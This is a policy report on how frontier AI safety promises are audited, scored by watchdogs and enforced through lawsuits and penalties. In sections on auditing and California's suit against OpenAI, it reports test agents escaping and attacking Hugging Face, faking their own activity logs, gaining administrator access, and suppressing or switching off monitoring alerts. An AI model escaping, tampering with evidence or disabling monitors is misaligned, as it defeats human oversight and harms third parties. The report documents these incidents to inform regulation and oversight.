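The accord's six signatories have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and these auditors may be the first to start work under any of these arrangements. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called its standards "morally binding".

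Each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls and monitoring are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company decides what the controls are meant to do, so the auditor checks compliance with the company's own intentions. Since an "evaluator" is enough, a company might be able to name an organisation that already tests its models. Like the internal teams, the auditors may start work before the companies have adopted minimum standards.

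The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. Directors who can overrule the chief executive could act on a bad report faster than a court, but no official or member of the public has a right to see the report. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal AI task force, has suggested in an interview that auditors could report to boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance and enforce it (described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). To do that, the government would need access to the reports and a law to enforce.

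The table compares these arrangements with the features of the Gujarat experiment.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois, from 2028 | California's 2026 laws | White House accord | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Developer | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | State would consider assigning auditors |
| Who pays | Central fund | Developer | Company | Company | Company |
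| Who checks the auditor's work | Technicians who repeat measurements | Nobody | Agency can investigate complaints | Nobody named | State could revoke a licence |
| Who must receive the full findings | Regulator | Developer | Company | Board committee | Regulators |

None of the arrangements adopted so far has any of the three main features of the Gujarat experiment: random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund and routine rechecking. Adding them would cost little. A state could charge each large frontier developer a fee, as Illinois already does to cover the cost of running its act. It could use the money to pay auditors chosen by lottery from a qualified list. A second auditor could then recheck a few findings from each audit without telling the first auditor in advance which ones.

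### How much an audit can establish

An auditor who reads only what a company provides can be less certain than one who searches the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Best existing practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
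| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the case of the skipped biological test, a Level 1 auditor might read the developer's test report and find nothing wrong. A Level 2 auditor could compare the report with the release log and question the engineer, but only a Level 4 auditor could be sure that nobody had altered the log. Logs can be altered even when the company is honest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, so an auditor may have to check whether the models, as well as the managers, have tampered with the evidence.

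Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have broad access, including to the model's internals, to records of training, computing use and governance, and to staff for interviews. They also want audits to cover models that only the company's own employees use. An Illinois audit could approach Level 2 if the auditor interprets "reasonably necessary" broadly, but the developer has a reason to argue for a narrow reading.

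A yearly audit goes out of date quickly when developers release models every few months. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and after a major release or serious incident, and would monitor software settings continuously.

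### Objections to relying on auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. According to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal, its representative warned that a registry would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants that investors rely on. The Chamber's objection still has merit, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But standards could take a long time to develop if nobody carries out audits to base them on. Auditors can start with release logs and other matters of fact, which require less scientific agreement.

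Qualified auditors are also scarce, and many have recently left the companies they would audit. AB 1405's 12-month rule bars some of the best qualified from auditing their former teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia and hire specialists as subcontractors, with an accreditation programme to maintain quality. Because there are few developers, a few good teams could audit them all. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work from a larger market for audits.

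Auditors depend more on each client because there are so few developers. An auditor with four equally large clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, and cannot easily find a replacement. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so they could keep working with them. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The Gujarat results suggest that who selects and pays the auditor matters at least as much as any code of conduct.

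Developers worry that audits could expose their secrets. A copy of a model's weights or a description of its security could be very valuable to a thief or a foreign government, and each auditor with access is another target. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The law firm Cooley also warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. For the public, those uses are much of the reports' value, but they give developers a reason to keep awkward facts out of the records that auditors will see. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Levi and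 colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, which could make a company safer even if outsiders never learned what the audit found.

A favorable audit may also persuade customers and officials to stop asking questions. In Gujarat, the old audits left the regulator worse informed than it would have been without them, because they certified polluting factories as clean. Careful readers would benefit if the auditor stated an assurance level and listed what it could not examine, but most people will see only that the developer passed. An audit of compliance should therefore state on its first page that the auditor did not judge whether the framework was adequate.

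The last common objection is that each state will require a different audit. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. For now this is a small problem, because only Illinois requires an audit and the three states' framework duties are nearly the same. Under SB 813, California's agency must also accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable. The burden would grow if California adopted its own safety standards and other states did the same. Even then, states could share one examination of the facts, such as which version of a model the testers saw, and each could apply its own standards to the findings.

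## Civil society organisations

A watchdog group can examine a developer without its approval and criticise it without losing a client. But it normally sees only what the company publishes, whereas an auditor can read confidential records. Under tripartism, a third party such as this would have all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the firm and an equal right to sue. The state AI laws give outside groups a small part of that information, but neither a seat in negotiations nor an equal right to sue.

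### Comparing promises with conduct

The Midas Project runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to developers' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The work requires careful reading but no inside access. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, the group compared OpenAI's system card with the framework then in force.

An earlier project checked whether sixteen companies had kept their promises from the 2024 Seoul summit. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment by February 2025. xAI published a fuller framework that August, six months after its own deadline. Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026, so publicity alone did not make every company comply.

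xAI's later conduct shows how hard it is to judge the effect of such scrutiny. After it released a coding model that broke its limit on dishonesty, its next model to attract the group's attention, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, Gallagher reports. The limit was 50 per cent. xAI may have made the model more honest because people were watching, or it may have aimed for a score just inside the limit.

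### Scoring the frameworks

Tracking can reveal a broken promise, but not whether the promise was worth much. For SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. A framework can score up to 100 per cent on each criterion, and it scores higher for saying "we will" than "we may consider".

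In the revised version of the study, scores run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The first version, from December 2025, had nearly the same range. No company scored above 10 per cent for looking for unknown kinds of risk. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that its framework fails two-thirds of any legal standard. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent. That figure is more useful to legislators, because it suggests that developers could promise much more than most of them do. However, 16 of the 65 best answers came from companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with less dangerous models can make strict promises more easily.

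The study also identified changes that a casual reader would miss. Between two versions of its framework in 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version mentioned doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the later one referred only to "historical rates".

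### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they thought right. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

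Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The table compares these results with SaferAI's for the five companies in both studies.

| | SaferAI: framework overall | SaferAI: governance | Index: safety framework | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | C+ |
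| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

The similar rankings support each other less than they appear to, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks. Where the two rankings differ, as on Meta and Google DeepMind, Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments, and Google's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other rankings also give credit for research and for what companies publish about each model.

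The Index partly measures agreement with its publisher. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the seven graders founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Mistral, which releases models for anyone to download and modify, told AFP that the Index did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

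### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues say they scored companies' documents, not their conduct. A score would therefore be too low for a company that had strong internal controls but wrote little about them, or too high for one that ignored its ambitious document. The researchers also checked whether a process was present, without judging how good it was. NVIDIA earned 75 per cent for risk culture largely by describing drills and interviews with its engineers. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the document the company wrote for SB 53 because the policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is therefore for promises that California could not enforce as a framework, and the company has since replaced that version of the policy.

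The Index includes more evidence of conduct, such as safety tests on the models and a record of serious incidents. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It published the Index on 7 July, and OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment. Two days later, agents in one of OpenAI's risk assessments began attacking Hugging Face. The graders had rewarded OpenAI for testing its models broadly and working with outside testers, but could not see that its test environment was insecure.

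Public scores still reward companies for making strict promises, which SB 53 makes legally riskier than vague ones. A company that says nothing also loses marks, which partly offsets the advantage of giving critics no material. But the reward is small. SaferAI ranked Anthropic first, and two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey.

### Reaching officials, legislators and the press

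Groups have had more effect when they reached an official who already had a decision to make. In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain campaign asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from losing control of the company. The following month OpenAI abandoned that part of its plan, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked with both offices. Both attorneys general were already reviewing the restructuring, so the change cannot be credited to the campaign alone. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex did not require a decision from California's Attorney General, who could decline to act without giving a reason and has not publicly acted on it.

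Encode's work on SB 53 had the clearest result. Encode sponsored the bill, which in California means that an outside group helps develop it and argues for it in the legislature. Encode and its allies obtained a legal duty for developers to follow a safety framework, but the same negotiations removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty. Encode had a role as sponsor while legislators wrote the rules, but the act gives it no part in discussions between the Attorney General and a developer about whether the developer broke them.

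Outside groups also help journalists explain technical disclosures. After the Hugging Face attack, Encode's Nathan Calvin told KQED that the attack was the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping and harming a third party. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said officials would probably treat the same intrusion by a foreign state as espionage. KQED also told the public that SB 53 did not require a report. Within three weeks state officials were answering legislators' questions about that gap, and the governor later asked for proposals to close it. The attack was alarming enough that officials might have acted even without the article.

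### Who can sue

Only an attorney general can sue over a broken framework under the three state AI laws, so four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued under California's unfair competition law instead. On 12 November 2026 they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports the lawsuit and the groups' claim that the companies forced them to divert resources from other work.

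That detail is essential to their case because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending money to counter a threat to its existing mission. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

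The order the plaintiffs want would stop developers whether or not they follow their frameworks. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups shut out of regulation to behave this way. The plaintiffs would answer that no framework makes this work safe enough. In a more modest suit, plaintiffs might accuse one developer of unfair competition for breaking its framework, and ask for an order to comply instead of a penalty. California courts often let plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes, but it is unclear whether they would allow it here.

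American environmental law gives outside groups much more information and legal power. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory must measure what it discharges and report the results, which the public can read. If its permit allows 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre and it keeps reporting 14, a group whose members use the river has most of the evidence it needs to sue. The group must warn the company and the government 60 days before suing, and it generally cannot sue if officials are already diligently prosecuting the violation. The court can impose a penalty, which goes to the US Treasury, and make the company pay the group's legal costs.

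| | Environmental group under the Clean Water Act | Watchdog under the state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Factories' own measurements, to compare with limits in their permits | Redacted frameworks and transparency reports; no confidential summaries or incident reports |
| A seat at the table | Can comment on draft permits and join a federal enforcement case | No role in enforcement; can lobby and comment on proposed rules |
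| Standing to enforce | Can sue over a continuing violation if officials do not | None |

Citizen suits can add to public enforcement. When federal enforcement weakened in the early 1980s, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups used factories' own pollution reports to bring many cases. Critics such as Michael Greve objected that groups chose cases that were easy to win, and that settlements often sent money to environmental projects the groups favoured. A violation that is easy to prove may do little harm, but officials still have to spend time responding to the suit.

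In a 2010 study, the economists Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack tested whether private suits displace public enforcement of the Clean Water Act. They found that private enforcement led to less official monitoring but more official penalties. Private groups therefore seem to have replaced some government inspections while making government sanctions more likely. That would be a poor trade-off in frontier AI, where outsiders cannot measure what a developer does and so could not make up for reduced official monitoring.

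A right to sue would also give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, so legislators would need to set minimum content too. They would also have to let citizens sue over violations that are wholly in the past, because a skipped test might count as past once the developer had released the model. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the Clean Water Act does not allow such suits. The Act's 60-day notice is worth copying, since it would make an attorney general decide whether to take the case, and a group could sue if the office did nothing.

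### Donors and subpoenas

Many AI watchdogs depend on a few wealthy donors, some of whom have interests in the industry. The Future of Life Institute owes much of its wealth to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth hundreds of millions of dollars, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and funds other AI safety groups, also led an early investment round in Anthropic, which tops the Index. Outside experts gave the grades, and there is no evidence that this connection affected them. But a group with one main donor can lose its budget if that person stops giving, and a developer can use the donor's interests to question the group's motives.

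In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home one evening in August, and that OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53 while the bill was still before the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former OpenAI employees.

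Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with Musk, a competitor. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their groups.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions. Companies in litigation routinely seek evidence from others, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But his explanation does not show why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill, or a list of the journalists a small watchdog had spoken to. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's approach.

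Even a subpoena that a group defeats can be expensive. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of its dispute with OpenAI. Employees who learn that a developer may demand a watchdog's messages also have a reason not to contact the watchdog. If legislators gave such groups access to unredacted frameworks or incident reports, they would also need to protect the groups' sources and help pay for their lawyers, because developers would have the most reason to target the groups with the most useful information.

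## Regulators, prosecutors and penalties

Watchdogs who spot a broken promise and employees who report one need a public official to act on it. No official is publicly known to have used SB 53's penalty clause in the act's first eleven months. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face, but he relied on older laws that cover any business.

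### What each body can do

California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand more detail, order a change or fine anyone. Its main work is preparing for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Bonta's office can do more, mostly because of other laws. It can serve an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, on a company it suspects of breaking state law. It needs a judge to enforce the subpoena if the company doesn't fully comply, to impose a penalty or to order changes to how the company works. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. A team that size can run one large case but could hardly check every new framework and system card as well.

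New York's office in the Department of Financial Services will be the first American body set up specifically for frontier developers. It can write disclosure rules and fine a developer for a missing disclosure statement, but only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. Illinois also leaves lawsuits to its attorney general, while its emergency management agency receives reports. Neither state has anything to enforce before 1 January 2027.

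The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, all without first going to court. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider as heavily for a misleading answer to a formal request as for a breach of its safety duties, so a company gains little by withholding information. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on research and innovation policy. Since the power to fine took effect in August 2026, the office has demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic explain their models' intrusions more fully, but no fine is publicly known.

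The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

### The letter from fifteen states

On 3 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The group, which included Brenna Bird of Iowa and the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of documents, protect staff who reported wrongdoing, and stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it ran them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

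None of the fifteen states has a frontier AI law, so the attorneys general instead cited consumer protection and data privacy statutes that OpenAI "may have violated". The demand to preserve documents had the most force, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. OpenAI could ignore the demand to stop testing unless a judge ordered it to comply. Stopping would also be risky, because a developer that no longer tests its models' hacking ability may unknowingly release a dangerous one.

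### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 29 or 30 September. The exact day is unclear because his office first posted *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) late on 30 September and updated it the next morning, and the text gives the date of service as "yesterday". This timing also explains why the Los Angeles Times dates the subpoena to September and International Business Times UK to October, when most of the press reported it.

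Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI's business, the nonprofit foundation that controls it, and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. Including the foundation could matter because a court order would also bind the organisation whose safety committee can halt a release.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI in fact deliberately removed safeguards for experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped for weeks before the attack, and then learned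 of the attack from the victim. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

He also cites OpenAI's later disclosures. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), these include an October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

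The second claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI can answer that tests of hacking ability help protect the same people.

California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI counted these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such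 as an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell because the company has not described them all.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He says it responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If this is accurate, subpoenas without quick judicial enforcement gave the state little that it could not have found online.

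California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar intrusions, which may help OpenAI argue that it behaved no worse than the rest of the industry. That argument is weaker against the deception claim, because competitors having the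 same problem would not make a false assurance true. No court has ruled on these issues.

### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law, which provides the $2,500 penalty, and the public nuisance statute. It does not list a claim under the 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made safety concessions to his office. A breach of SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. News accounts of the case do not mention this argument.

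The Unfair Competition Law is easier to apply here than the newer SB 53. California officials had already concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, Bonta would have had to show that its safeguards were not "appropriate", the word OpenAI chose for the binding version. SB 53's ban on false statements covers fewer subjects than the older law and excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Under the older law, the state has to show only that a statement about anything the company sells or does was likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. In return for this easier proof, Bonta accepted a penalty of $2,500 per violation instead of one of up to $1 million.

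Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a guide from the compliance industry, advises companies to treat every published safety claim as something a regulator could test against internal records. California has a good precedent for this. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court let a case proceed against Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and rejected the argument that free speech fully protected them. A safety framework is a similar kind of statement, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to keep publishing one. General law can then be used to punish misleading promises in those frameworks.

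Deception law and the nuisance claim together still leave gaps. A vague promise is hard to enforce and just as hard to prove false, and deception law does not cover a developer that is open about its recklessness. The nuisance claim could reach such a developer, but a judge would then have to decide how much monitoring and containment is enough. An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, although they would certainly take note of it.

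General law also covers companies too small for SB 53's penalties, and it applies in every state. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit filed in June under Florida's consumer law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The suit names Altman personally, which none of the frontier AI acts provides for. At least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on users by November, according to the Associated Press.

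### When a penalty deters

If *G* is what a company gains by breaking a rule, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of having to pay it, the penalty deters a company that cares only about money when *pF* is greater than *G*.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has promised a test that would delay a new model by a month, and the delay would cost $50 million. That is 3 per cent of a month's revenue, so it is a reasonable assumption. The table shows how likely the penalty must be before skipping the test becomes unprofitable.

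| Law and number of violations | Maximum penalty | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter, even if payment is certain |
| SB 53, one violation for each of 100 days | $100 million | 50 per cent |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter, even if payment is certain |
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by each of two defendants | $400,000 | Cannot deter, even if payment is certain |
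| Unfair Competition Law, 100,000 violations by one defendant | $250 million | 20 per cent |
| EU, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | $600 million | About 8 per cent |

In America the size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, at $2,500 each, California's suit could cost OpenAI less in penalties than a senior researcher's yearly pay. But courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI published its assurances to a far larger audience, so a similar approach could lead to a large total penalty. A company deciding whether to skip a test can't know which approach a judge will take.

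The EU's fine grows with the company, so it deters a large developer about as well as a small one. But 3 per cent is the maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine in this example would be $60 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 83 per cent to deter the developer.

Other losses can matter more than the fine. If a judge ordered the model off the market for three months, the developer would lose $150 million at the same rate. If customers also cancelled $50 million in contracts, a single SB 53 violation would cost it $201 million. With a one in four chance of being caught, the expected loss is just over $50 million, barely enough to deter skipping the test. If judges issued such an order only half the time, the expected loss would fall to about $31 million and the developer would do better to skip the test.

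Reputational damage is hard to measure, but concern about it may help explain why OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 before any attorney general had sued over the attack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may also have wanted to shape a law that it expected legislators to tighten anyway. A skipped test that harms nobody would attract far less attention, so concern about reputation protects the public least in the cases that SB 53 was meant to catch.

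The arithmetic also fails for the worst outcomes, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by non-profits against five developers, cites a warning Anthropic gave prospective investors in November. The company said the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

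### The missing steps

The table places the available sanctions on Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, from mildest to most severe. Illinois's arrangement is like New York's, but without the rule-making office.

| Response | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Meetings and letters | Meetings and letters | Discussions with the AI Office |
| Demand for information | Subpoena under general law | Disclosure rules; subpoena under general law | Formal request; the office's own tests of the model |
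| Order to correct a fault | Only from a court | Only from a court, unless the office's rules allow it | From the Commission |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation, from a court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, from a court | Up to 3 per cent of turnover, from the Commission |
| Halting or withdrawing a model | Only from a court | Only from a court | From the Commission |
| Loss of a licence | No licence exists | Disclosure statement, which does not depend on safety | No licence exists |

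California's enforcement pyramid lacks a middle step between a letter that a company can ignore and a lawsuit that may last for years. Officials cannot issue a notice that requires a developer to fix a named fault by a given date. A developer that had skipped a test could comply with such a notice by running the test, and officials would sue only if it refused.

The strongest sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, are also missing. Bonta could ask a judge for an emergency order against a dangerous model and get one within days, but he would need evidence that OpenAI has allegedly refused to give him. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom's September order called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. The emergency shutdowns that his advisers then recommended would need a new law.

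A Commission official has said that the AI Act's rules do not apply during testing. If that is right, the Commission might not have been able to use even its power to withdraw a model, the most severe sanction in any of these laws, during the July attack.

### Capture and political dependence

California's government depends heavily on the companies it oversees. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, about 90 per cent of the national total, and that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of it. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. A governor who wants to keep that surplus has a reason not to drive either company away.

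So far the influence is clearer in how legislators wrote the law than in how officials enforce it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that, a year before SB 53, eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the stricter SB 1047. Bonta, who is elected separately from the governor and does not have to balance the budget, still sued one of the state's most valuable companies.

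Elected prosecutors have a different weakness, which is that they may favor cases that make headlines, such as a notorious cyberattack, over a missing biological test that might interest nobody. Bonta, for example, has announced no action over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. An agency with a fixed duty to check frameworks, as New York's could become, would be less likely to choose cases for publicity, though companies might capture it more easily.

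### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress could take these cases away from the states by passing a federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a pre-emption provision in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The following month President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. Some Republican state officials have not followed Trump's lead, including all fifteen attorneys general who wrote to Altman in August.

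A reasonable argument for one federal law is that the danger from a frontier model crosses state borders, and a federal agency could build a larger expert staff than any state. This argument justifies replacing the state laws only if the federal law has comparable duties and someone to enforce them. If Congress overrode the state laws and added nothing, developers would still write voluntary frameworks, but no prosecutor could sue them simply for breaking one.

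The California lawsuit might be more likely to survive pre-emption than a case under SB 53. A clause that overrode state laws written specifically for AI could leave in place ordinary consumer and nuisance laws, which apply to businesses in any industry. Much would depend on the wording, and companies would have a strong reason to ask for a broader clause.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no penalty for breaking it. The signatories called it a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". A company would break no law by missing the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor, but it might break the law by telling customers that it had complied. The Federal Trade Commission has already used its general power over deception against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes, and state attorneys general could do the same here.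 This would work for a definite promise, such as hiring an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company never "aimed" to convene a board committee.

### Whether officials should have stronger powers

Both sides can find support in the California case. OpenAI allegedly withheld most of what it knew from an attorney general with a subpoena, the maximum penalty for one breach of its framework is tiny compared with its revenue, and no state official could have stopped the July tests without going to court. These facts support larger fines and a power to act before a trial ends.

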